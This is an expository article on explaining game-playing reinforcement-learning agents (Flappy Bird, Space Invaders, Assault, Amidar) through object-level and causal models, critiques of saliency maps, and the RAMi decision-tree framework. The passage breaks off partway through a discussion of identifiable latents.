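# Explaining game-playing reinforcement-learning agents with object-level and causal models

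## What an object-level or causal explanation of a game-playing agent is

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions to collect reward. Many of the best-studied agents play video games using a neural network that takes in the screen's pixels and selects actions, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent fired or jumped at a given moment. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed scheme for classifying them.

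An object-level explanation starts from a list of the things on the screen and their properties, as in "the agent flapped because the bird was about to drop below the gap". This can be more specific than a saliency map, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the pixels to which the agent's output is most sensitive. A bright patch over a pipe doesn't show whether the pipe's height, distance or colour mattered. A causal explanation uses a model from which one can work out what would change if something in the game were different. Many explanations are both object-level and causal, but a rule about birds and gaps that is only fitted to recordings of play is object-level without being causal.

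### Agents, policies and action values

At each step of the game, the agent receives a state (the information it has about the game) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which may be zero or negative, and a new state. The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The agent learns to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting less. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

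The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values needs nothing else to play, since it can pick the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards what the step revealed:

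Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and α the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for "do nothing" in some state is 0.2, α is 0.1, and doing nothing leads to a crash with reward −1. The crash ends the game, so there is no future value to add, and the estimate falls to 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08. Deep Q-learning uses the same idea but replaces the table of estimates with a neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN), because a game seen as pixels has far too many states to list.

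Actor-critic methods train two outputs together. The actor is the policy, which gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. Training raises an action's probability when the action turns out better than the critic's estimate and lowers it when the action turns out worse. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) does this with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. The choice of method affects what there is to explain. A DQN produces a value for each action, so one can see how much more reward it expected from flapping than from not flapping. An A3C actor produces probabilities, and a probability of 0.9 for flapping doesn't show how large that difference was.

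### Three games as lists of objects

In Flappy Bird, a row of pipes scrolls towards a bird, and the agent can flap or do nothing. In the version documented on PyGame Learning Environment's *FlappyBird* page, the agent receives +1 for each pipe it passes, and the game ends with −1 if the bird touches a pipe or the ground or flies off the top of the screen. The software can also provide the state as eight numbers: the bird's height and speed, then the distance and the upper and lower edges of the gap for each of the next two pipes. Rewards vary between versions. PyPI's *flappy-bird-gymnasium* package adds +0.1 for every frame the bird stays alive, so an agent trained there is also rewarded for surviving, and an explanation of its aims would have to include that.

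In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon sideways under rows of descending aliens. The cannon and the aliens shoot at each other, with shields in between. The Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page, part of the documentation for the standard Atari test software, lists six actions: do nothing, fire, move left, move right, and move in either direction while firing. Shooting aliens earns points, with more for those in the back rows. For a two-player variant, the Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page lists 5 to 30 points per alien and 100 for the ship that crosses the top of the screen. The game ends when the player runs out of lives or the aliens reach the ground.

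Assault also has a cannon that moves sideways. According to the Farama Foundation's *Assault* page, a mother ship above the cannon keeps releasing smaller drones, which the player must destroy while dodging their fire. There are seven actions, and the reward comes from the score. The documentation of OCAtari, a package that turns Atari frames into lists of objects, adds that the cannon can shoot sideways as well as up and has a temperature meter, both of which matter for modelling.

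*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes each object by its category, position, size and colour. Its *RAM extraction mode* also stores the object's previous position, so one can calculate its speed. A colour Atari frame contains 100,800 numbers (210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each), but a few dozen numbers can describe most of the game.

A short list of object positions can give an agent enough information to play. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents in eight Atari games using only object positions from the last two frames, and these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. The experiment did not test whether a network trained on pixels computes anything resembling that list.

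Small, fast objects are also hard to extract. OCAtari has two extraction methods, one that reads the console's memory and one that filters the picture by colour. Delfosse and colleagues compared them over 500 frames using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious detections (100 is perfect agreement). With a DQN agent playing Space Invaders, the two methods scored 99.2 for aliens but only 42.6 for bullets. They scored 41.0 for enemy missiles in Assault. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the memory method deliberately keeps track of objects that blink or are hidden. But bullets kill the player, so an explanation built on a faulty list of bullets will be wrong about an important part of the game.

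These games suit the research because they have few objects and definite rules, the score can serve as the reward, and a researcher can stop the game, change something and run it again. They are also simple enough for a person to notice when an explanation is silly. However, Atari games are entirely deterministic, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, an agent can reach top performance by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. An explanation of such an agent in terms of aliens and bullets would be false, even if it sounded sensible. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the current version of the software, it does this with a probability of 25%.

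### Structural causal models, on one frame of Flappy Bird

Take a single moment with made-up numbers, measuring height upwards. The bird is at height 50 with speed −3, so it is falling. It is just reaching a pipe whose gap spans 48 to 60. Three equations give the next frame:

- new speed = +4 if the bird flaps, otherwise old speed − 1
- new height = old height + new speed
- the bird passes if its new height lies within the gap, otherwise it crashes

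Without a flap, the bird's speed becomes −4 and its height 46, which is below the gap, so it crashes. With a flap, its speed becomes +4 and its height 54, so it passes through the gap.

This is most of a structural causal model. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as having four parts: the variables of interest, a set of outside variables that the model doesn't explain, one equation for each variable of interest that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. For the bird, the position of the gap is an outside variable, because the game draws it at random. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from the flap to the speed, from the speed to the height, and from the height to passing or crashing. No arrow runs straight from the flap to passing, because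 a flap helps only through speed and height. Similarly, in the paper's example of sailors with scurvy, fruit prevents the disease only through vitamin C.

The equations are short because they are about objects. Andersen (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments*, tried to predict the next picture from the current picture and the action. Training took about 160 hours per game on 60,000 recorded steps, with another 40,000 kept for testing. For Flappy Bird, the network produced only noise, which Andersen attributed to the scrolling background. Better pixel predictors exist, but even a perfect one would give the reader another picture without the reasons behind it.

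An intervention forces one variable to a value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Deng and colleagues write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after forcing X to the value x, to distinguish it from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x. For game-playing agents, the two can differ greatly. A competent agent doesn't press the flap button when the bird is safely placed, so in recordings of its play, frames without a flap rarely end in a crash. A bird forced never to flap would soon hit the ground, even though the recordings could make not flapping look safe.

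A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Here, the agent flapped and the bird passed through the gap. To work out what would have happened without the flap, we keep all external factors as they were (here, the gap at 48 to 60), set the flap to "no", and recompute. The bird's height would have been 46, which is below the gap, so it would have crashed.

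In this example, an intervention and a counterfactual lead to the same calculation. They can differ only if the game involves chance. Suppose a gust of wind lifts the bird by 3 in one frame out of four. If the bird doesn't flap, it has a three in four chance of crashing, since with a gust it reaches 49 and just gets through. Now suppose the bird did flap and ended up at 57, which is possible only with a gust. Had it not flapped in that frame, it would certainly have reached 49 and passed, even though the odds beforehand were three to one for a crash. This is why Deng and colleagues rank counterfactuals above interventions, and interventions above correlations, with each level requiring more knowledge than the one below.

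### Modelling the game and modelling the agent

The three equations let us calculate what would have happened if the bird had not flapped, but not whether this agent would have flapped if the gap had been lower.

The reason is that the model lacks an equation for flapping. Flapping is a variable too, and the policy determines it: flap = π(height, speed, gap). This equation didn't matter for the question about not flapping, because forcing the flap to "no" removes it. But when the gap moves and the flap can respond, the answer depends on the equation.

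Two imaginary agents could follow different rules. Agent A flaps whenever falling would take the bird below 48, and agent B flaps whenever falling would take it below the lower edge of the gap. They act identically in the frame above and in every other frame where that edge is at 48. If the gap instead spans 40 to 52, agent B lets the bird fall to 46 and passes, while agent A flaps, rises to 54 and hits the upper pipe. The game's equations are the same for both agents, so studying those equations could not tell the agents apart. Agent A relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlated with success in training and fails when that correlation breaks.

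Flapping would be a mistake with the lower gap. To infer that a good agent therefore wouldn't flap, we have to assume it is good for the right reasons, which is often what we want to find out.

An environment model describes how the game changes from one moment to the next, including how it responds to actions. A policy model describes how the agent's outputs depend on what it observes. Saulières's survey similarly distinguishes human-readable versions of the game from interpretable policies. One way to get a policy model is to train a surrogate, a simple model that copies the network's outputs. Of the 34 surrogate policies that Saulières lists, 17 are decision trees. The alternative is to test the agent itself by moving the gap in the picture, feeding the picture to the network and checking its output.

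Neither kind of model can replace the other. Agent A's rule, written out in full, contains nothing about pipes, so it can't show that a crash is coming. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* that a policy alone is not enough to answer "why not?" questions, which concern things that didn't happen. They model the effects of actions on the game instead. Some questions need both models. For example, working out what the final score would have been without that one flap requires running the game from the altered frame and letting the agent choose again at every later frame.

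Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" only for the policy side, which causes some confusion. A counterfactual explanation, as Saulières defines it, identifies what one would have to change in the input to get a different output from the agent. In the original frame, lowering the gap by 2 is enough to stop agent B from flapping. No change to the gap would stop agent A, but raising the bird from 50 to 52 would. The logic is the same as before, applied to the policy's equation instead of the game's.

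### What an evaluation can measure

Researchers test explanations in quite different ways, and a good result in one kind of test implies little about the others.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the agent. It is typically measured as the share of frames in which a surrogate picks the same action as the agent. This measure can overstate fidelity. If an agent flaps in one frame out of ten, a surrogate that never flaps agrees with it 90% of the time. The result also depends on which frames are tested. On recordings in which the gap's lower edge stays at 48, agent A's rule would pick the same action as agent B every time.

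An environment model is correct about the game to the extent that its predictions match what the game then does, for example if it predicts a height of 46 and the actual height is 46. The three equations above are perfectly correct, but they have no fidelity to any agent because they don't include one. Published evaluations sometimes mix correctness with fidelity. Madumal and colleagues wanted to know whether their learned models were faithful to the problem, and they tested this partly by measuring how well the models predicted the agent's next action.

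Simplicity is the easiest property of an explanation to measure, for example by counting the leaves of a decision tree or the variables in a sentence. A rule short enough to remember will usually miss cases that the network handles differently. Shortening an explanation can also leave out steps that a particular reader needs.

Testing whether an explanation is useful to people requires an experiment with people. Madumal and colleagues showed 120 participants an agent playing, gave them explanations, and separately measured how well they predicted its next action, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and none of them guarantees fidelity. For example, people who are wrongly told that agent A responds to the gap will find the explanation sensible and predict every flap correctly as long as the lower edge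 stays at 48.

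## Testing saliency maps by changing the objects on the screen

Watching agents A and B play Flappy Bird was not always enough to tell them apart. A saliency map might help, since making one involves changing pixels on the screen and checking whether the network's output changes. But people interpret the result as a fact about objects, such as the bird and the gaps, so researchers had to change the objects themselves to test that interpretation.

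### Blurring the screen one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the method known as perturbation saliency. They trained A3C agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, then blurred one small spot of the current frame at a time and measured how much the output changed. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here, I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong gives the network less information about where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that don't belong there.

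The saliency of the spot is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u stands for the actor's raw scores for the actions, before the network turns them into probabilities. A second map does the same with the critic's estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 spots on their frames of 80 by 80 pixels.

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for flapping and 1.0 for doing nothing, and blurring a pipe changes them to 1.4 and 1.2. The agent is now less likely to flap, and the saliency is ½ (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.2. If the blur had changed the scores to 2.6 and 0.8 instead, the agent would be more likely to flap, but the saliency would still be 0.2. If both scores had risen by 1, the saliency would be 1, five times as high, but the probabilities would not change because they depend only on the difference between the scores. So a bright patch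 means that the blur changed the scores, but the agent's action probabilities may not have changed.

### What researchers read into the maps

Greydanus and colleagues watched videos of these maps and described the agents' strategies. In Space Invaders, they had been unsure whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or aimed at individual ones. The maps convinced them that it aimed, because the actor's map lit up over one alien and the agent later shot it. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The critic's map lit up over the tunnel's location within 20 frames and stayed lit. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". They also concluded from the maps that their Pong agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent.

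In one controlled test, Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert agent's actions and added "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that revealed the expert's choice. Control agents got random hints. Both scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart from their play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. This is decent evidence that the method can find a shortcut when the shortcut is a fixed patch of pixels. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), though, this is the only case in which they verified the maps, and they had planted the answer themselves, which they had not done for "aiming" or "tunnelling".

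Researchers rarely tested the claims they based on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 such claims about game-playing agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three were accompanied by further experiments. One claim was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when its map shifts from the other cars to the distance counter. Another was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove either claim.

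In one of the three exceptions, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions. They tested this by adding just one extra pellet, right next to a path the agent knew from training. The agent made its usual moves and left the pellet uneaten.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general method. They start from a causal diagram of the agent and the game. The game's drawing code turns the game's state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, into pixels. The network turns the pixels into scores for the actions, and the chosen action changes the state. A saliency method changes the pixels directly, so it can produce a picture that the drawing code would never produce from any state. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state and let the game draw the picture as usual.

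They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but leaves the game state as it was. Most saliency methods do this.
- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept under test, as when a mirrored wall of bricks still has a tunnel in it.
- A "fat-hand" intervention alters other relevant things along with the one under test, for example by teleporting the player to a new place.

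They also ask researchers to write each claim in a fixed form: some concept is salient, which implies that the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball there. This claim can be tested, because if the agent recognises tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright patch on the saliency map with it.

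They ran the experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games whose state can be edited directly. They trained agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C, on Breakout and on Amidar, a game in the style of Pac-Man. In Amidar, the player runs along a grid of tracks, earns points for each new segment and has to avoid five enemies. For every altered state, they made perturbation maps, Jacobian maps and object maps. Jacobian maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, and object maps compare the output with and without an object.

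The Breakout prediction failed. Shifting the bricks left weakened the saliency around the tunnel, and shifting them right strengthened it. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either. So the saliency depended on the tunnel's position on the screen. The experiment didn't measure where the agent then sent the ball and therefore doesn't show whether the agent aimed at tunnels, but the bright patch on the saliency map can't be used as evidence that it did.

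In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, even though the digits have no effect on the game. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the display, averaging over 50 runs of 1000 steps. They reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but they hardly changed the saliency of the score. The resets and random numbers lowered the reward most.

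I'd be a mistake to conclude that the maps were simply wrong here.

The agent depended on the digits, since it played worse when they changed, but the map looked much the same whether the change was nearly harmless or fatal. Across the four changes, the correlation between the shift in reward and the shift in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The main text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but the p-values in its appendix make three of the four clearly significant. The link is better described as weak than absent. Even at the highest correlation for any map type, 0.286, either shift accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

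The third claim was that enemies are brighter on saliency maps when they come close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked 1000 recorded frames and then moved the enemies nearer and farther. With object maps, the correlations between distance and saliency in the recordings had different signs for different enemies, and after the interventions they were all between −0.063 and 0.039. With perturbation maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close in the recordings, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a statistically significant effect, and it was small (−0.126). Smaller samples may explain part of this difference, but we would also expect it if closeness and brightness merely tended to occur together in normal play.

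Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring and not for explaining. They tested only two games and one training method, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but surely whoever makes the claim about aiming has to prove it. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the maps as primarily an exploratory tool in this field, and tried to make their use more systematic.

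### Removing one object at a time

Object maps deal with part of the problem by asking about things instead of spots. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found objects by sliding a small template picture of each one across the frame and looking for matches. On 100 labelled images per game, this never reported an object that wasn't there, and it found 88% to 96% of the real ones, depending on the game. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and calculated

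w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where a is the action the agent chose. If w is positive, the agent expects more reward with the object there, and Li and colleagues call the object "good". If w is negative, the object is "bad". Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, used the same measure and tried the maps out on 40 people.

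In one Ms. Pacman frame, a ghost was just to the left of Pac-Man, and the agent went left anyway. Its object map highlighted a pellet beyond the ghost but not the ghost. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the agent went for the pellet without detecting the ghost. This interpretation is more specific than a blurred spot on a map could support, and it is consistent with the numerical results.

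However, w measures only an object's effect on the value of the action the agent chose. Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 4, and that without the ghost these values would be 8 and 7. Then w is −3 and the saliency map marks the ghost as a very bad object, but the agent goes left with or without it. Explaining the choice requires comparing how removing the ghost changes the value of each available action.

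Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, compare all the action probabilities at once. Their system, LangXRL, uses an image-recognition network to outline each object with a mask m, which is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the frame by 1 − m sets the object's pixels to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The object's influence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's action probabilities before and after the object is removed. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, from 0 bits if they are identical to 1 bit if they don't overlap. If removing a pipe lowers the probability of flapping from 0.9 to 0.5, the pipe's influence is about 0.15 bits.

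An object can also matter indirectly, by affecting another object that later affects the agent. To capture this, LangXRL builds an influence graph with one layer per time step and one node per object. It draws an edge from an object to an object in the next layer if the first object's influence on the second exceeds a threshold. To find how much an early object matters for a later decision, it treats the edges as pipes with limited capacity and calculates the maximum flow from the object to the decision. LangXRL then picks the object that most influences the decision and the object that the decision most influences, and uses them to fill in a template, producing explanations such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian."

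Wu and colleagues tested the system on simulated driving and StarCraft II with 14 people, but not on Atari games. The method has two weaknesses. First, the maximum flow is a calculated upper limit on the influence, and nobody removed the early object and continued the game to see what happened. Second, the formula needs action probabilities, which the agent has but an enemy run by the game's own code may not, so it is unclear what the edges into such objects measure. The words "to avoid" in the sentence come from the template, and the agent may brake for pedestrians without any tendency to avoid them in other ways.

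### Frames the agent never saw

All of these methods may also produce frames unlike any the agent encountered in training. Setting an alien's pixels to zero in Space Invaders makes the alien disappear into the black background, but doing the same to a pipe in Flappy Bird leaves a black, pipe-shaped hole in the coloured background. If the network's output then changes a lot, this could be because the pipe mattered or because the network was never trained on frames with such holes.

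This problem is worse for agents that work out speed from several frames. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the latest frame, and LangXRL's basic measure masks an object at a single time step. To such an agent, a bullet that disappears between frames is different from a bullet that was never fired.

Image-recognition researchers have encountered the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes how replacing pixels with a fixed value distorted tests of saliency maps, which led researchers to fill the gap with something that resembles real images. Another option is to make blank areas part of the agent's normal input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method called OCCAM that does this by blanking out everything except the objects before the frame reaches the network.

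Atrey and colleagues edited the game state, which avoids visual artifacts because the game's own code draws every frame. These edits can still create situations that never come up in play, such as an Amidar board with a segment already filled at the start. The difference might affect the agent even if a person would barely notice it.

### An agent that had memorised its moves

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe training a DQN agent to play Amidar as part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would even run towards an enemy and turn off into a side track at the last moment. The researchers wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going".

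The researchers couldn't get any sensible explanations, because the agent didn't react consistently to the altered situations. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software, so they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. The score fell sharply every time. They compared the agent to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so, and doesn't know what to do in a scene that isn't in the script.

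The detailed experiments are in Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, filling in one of the 88 segments before the game started cut the agent's reward about tenfold, even though it left the agent with less to do. They also added a segment, shifted one enemy along its path, removed one to four enemies, and started the player in random places. Filled segments and random starts hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment. Its network also consistently overestimated future reward.

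To check whether the altered games were just harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered version. In four of the five versions, the new agents reached between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward, so those changes hadn't made the game much harder to learn. In the version with fewer enemies, the new agent reached only 14%, which is strange because fewer enemies should make the game easier.

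These results also change how to interpret the enemy test by Atrey and colleagues, who found almost no link between an enemy's distance and its saliency in Amidar. The maps may have failed to show that the agent was avoiding enemies. But if their agent had also memorised a route, it wasn't avoiding enemies, and the maps were right not to show avoidance. The experiment refutes the human interpretation of the maps, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

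More varied training can reduce memorising. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random moves, the agent's reward nearly doubled in all the altered versions. Druce and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 variants of the game CoinRun. DQN then coped with 80% of new variants, and PPO, a method that trains the policy directly, coped with 90%. Giving agents a list of objects does not eliminate the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents with object-based input coped better with visual changes but still relied on shortcuts when the game's dynamics changed.

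Druce and colleagues call the Amidar agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which seems a bit too strong. One can still remove the enemy and run the network to see exactly what the agent would do, although the results can't be summarized as a short rule about enemies and segments. A true explanation would be that the agent repeats moves that worked from the usual start and often freezes if the board looks different. This is disappointing as an account of strategy, but it would help anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

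### Why recordings can't settle it

The DeepMind report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument with small grid games. In one, an agent walks up a corridor with a grass or sand floor and turns left or right to collect a pill. One agent trained only in mazes where each floor type was always paired with the same pill side, and another trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In recordings from the mazes with the fixed pairing, both agents turn left with probability 0.996 when the pill is on the left.

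Now the researchers place the pill on the left by force, whatever the floor. The second agent still turns left with a probability of 0.996, but the first drops to 0.536. It had been following the floor. The calculation behind this is

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

with the sum running over the two floor types. An agent that only follows the floor turns left on one type and right on the other, so with each type half the time the result is about 0.5. One of the terms in the sum is the probability of turning left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "wrong" type. That combination never occurs in the recordings. A million more hours of them wouldn't supply the missing number, and somebody has to build the maze.

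In a second game, which tests memory, the agent sees a cue at the start of a wide corridor and has to turn the correct way at the end. An agent with no internal memory succeeds at least 97% of the time by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 11% for one cue and under 1% for the other, while an agent with internal memory stayed at 99.6%.

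Researchers can also measure indirect effects by forcing changes in the game, instead of calculating flows as LangXRL does. In a game with a key and a door, one agent fetches the key mainly when the door is closed, and another always fetches it. Déletang and colleagues forced the door open or shut and recorded whether the agent took the key, then forced the key to be taken or left and recorded the reward. Chaining the two results gives the door's effect on the reward through the key, which is 0.234 for the first agent and 0.001 for the second.

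The most useful experiment for something like the Amidar agent is a simple test of where it performs well. In one such test, an agent trained with rewards only in the southern part of a room collects 98.6% of the rewards placed there, but 71% of those in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. These results don't explain any single move, but they show where the agent's performance drops, and this kind of test works even if the agent has no coherent strategy.

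These tests require somebody to think of the right thing to change. Déletang and colleagues could identify the floor as a factor in their tiny maze, but they admit that finding such factors is laborious and that they don't know how to automate it. In an Atari game, a list of objects at least provides candidates to test, though in Amidar the list would have to include the score display.

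## Represent and Mimic: learning objects from the pixels of Flappy Bird, Space Invaders and Assault

Removing an enemy or moving a tunnel only works if someone has already defined enemies and tunnels. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to find the objects in the pixels without any labels. In its framework, Represent And Mimic (RAMi), a network called IMONet (Identifiable Multi-Object Network) first turns each frame into a short list of numbers meant to describe its objects. A small decision tree then learns to use those numbers to reproduce the agent's evaluation of its actions.

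The agent plays from pixels and never uses the list. IMONet learns from recorded frames, actions and rewards, not from the inside of the agent's network. A number on the list therefore describes the picture, and the tree is needed to determine whether the agent responds to that number.

### The agents and the recordings

The Flappy Bird agent is a DQN, and the agents for Space Invaders and Assault use A3C. The Flappy Bird agent gets a reward of 0.1 for an ordinary step, +1 for passing a pipe and −1 for crashing. In the other two games, the agents get +1 for each alien they destroy.

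Liu and colleagues then recorded the trained agents at play. The agents chose their highest-rated action 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. The dataset has 50,000 steps, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Only about 500 of the 50,000 actions are random, so the recordings mostly show situations that a competent agent reaches. Frames with the bird far below the gap will be rare, so IMONet has little chance to learn what they look like.

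Each step consists of a frame, an action, a reward and a target for the tree. The target is the action's advantage, which is its action value minus the value of the state:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If flapping is worth 3.2 and the state as a whole is worth 3.0, flapping has an advantage of 0.2. For algorithms that don't produce action values, such as A3C, Liu and colleagues suggest using V(s′) + r − V(s), where s′ is the state that followed and r is the reward. This makes the advantage depend partly on luck. If the critic's estimate falls from 5.0 to 4.6 because an alien happens to fire, and there is no reward, the agent's action gets an advantage of −0.4, even if every other action would have turned out just as badly.

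### From a frame to 48 numbers

IMONet builds on *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019), a design for pictures of simple 3D scenes. MONet divides a picture among a fixed number of slots, so that each slot ideally holds one object or the background. According to *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most later methods for learning objects without labels also use slots.

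Masks divide the image among the slots. A slot's mask gives the share of each pixel, from 0 to 1, that belongs to that slot. In MONet, an attention network produces the masks one after another. At each pixel, it assigns a fraction of the remaining share to the current slot, and the last slot gets the rest.

With three slots, the network might assign 0.1 of a pixel on the bird to the first slot, leaving 0.9. If it then assigns a fifth of the remainder to the second slot, the second mask is 0.18 at that pixel and the third is 0.72. The masks always add up to 1 at each pixel, so every part of the frame is fully divided among the slots.

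Next, for each slot, an encoder network takes the frame and the slot's mask and describes the slot with 16 numbers. These are called latent variables, or latents, because nobody observes them directly or defines them in advance. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the system draws a value from the corresponding bell curve. IMONet has three slots, so a frame of 128 by 128 pixels with three values each, or 49,152 numbers, becomes 3 × 16 = 48 numbers.

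To rebuild the frame, a decoder network turns each slot's 16 numbers back into a full picture and a mask. The system weights the three pictures by their masks and adds them up. At the pixel above, the third slot's picture has a weight of 72%. The parts of a slot's picture outside its mask barely affect the result. In the 3D scenes, Burgess and colleagues found that the pictures of floors and walls continued sensibly behind the objects.

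Someone still has to choose the number of slots. Liu and colleagues looked at frames to find a plausible range, then took the smallest number that allowed good enough reconstructions. They used three slots for each game.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts all of these networks together to maximise

log Σ mₖ p(s | zₖ) − β KL[q(z | s, a, r, m) ‖ p(z | a, r)] − λ KL[q(m | s, a, r) ‖ p(m | z)]

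Here s is the frame, a is the action, r is the reward, m is the masks, z is the latents, and k is the slot number. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weights β and λ are both 0.5.

The first term is high if the rebuilt frame resembles the original. The second penalizes latents that stray from the prior, the model's distribution over latents before it processes the frame. Because adding information to the latents increases this penalty, a detail is worth including only if it improves the rebuilt frame enough to compensate. The third term penalizes masks that the decoder can't reproduce from the latents.

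Although this formula does not define what an object is, Burgess and colleagues expected objects to emerge because a network of limited size should be better at rebuilding similar parts one at a time than a whole scene at once. They tested this by replacing the learned masks with fixed ones. The rebuilt pictures were clearly more accurate with the true outlines of the floor, walls and objects than with everything in a single slot, and they were least accurate with outlines taken from a different picture.

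This is good evidence that the training favours some kind of sensible division. But it favours whichever division makes the frames easiest to rebuild, which may not be the one a player would choose. In Space Invaders, for example, a single slot for all the yellow shapes near the top of the screen might rebuild that part of the frame very well.

### Why one latent may not mean one thing

Latents are disentangled if each tracks a single thing that can vary, such as the bird's height or the length of a pillar. They are identifiable if the data allow only one set of latents, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. Liu and colleagues want both properties. A tree that splits on the fifth latent is hard to understand if that latent mixes height and length. If training IMONet again produced different latents, the tree could give a different explanation of the same agent.

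The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE), and an ordinary VAE guarantees neither property. Suppose the bird's height h and the gap's height g vary independently, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new numbers:

- u = (h + g) / √2
- v = (h − g) / √2

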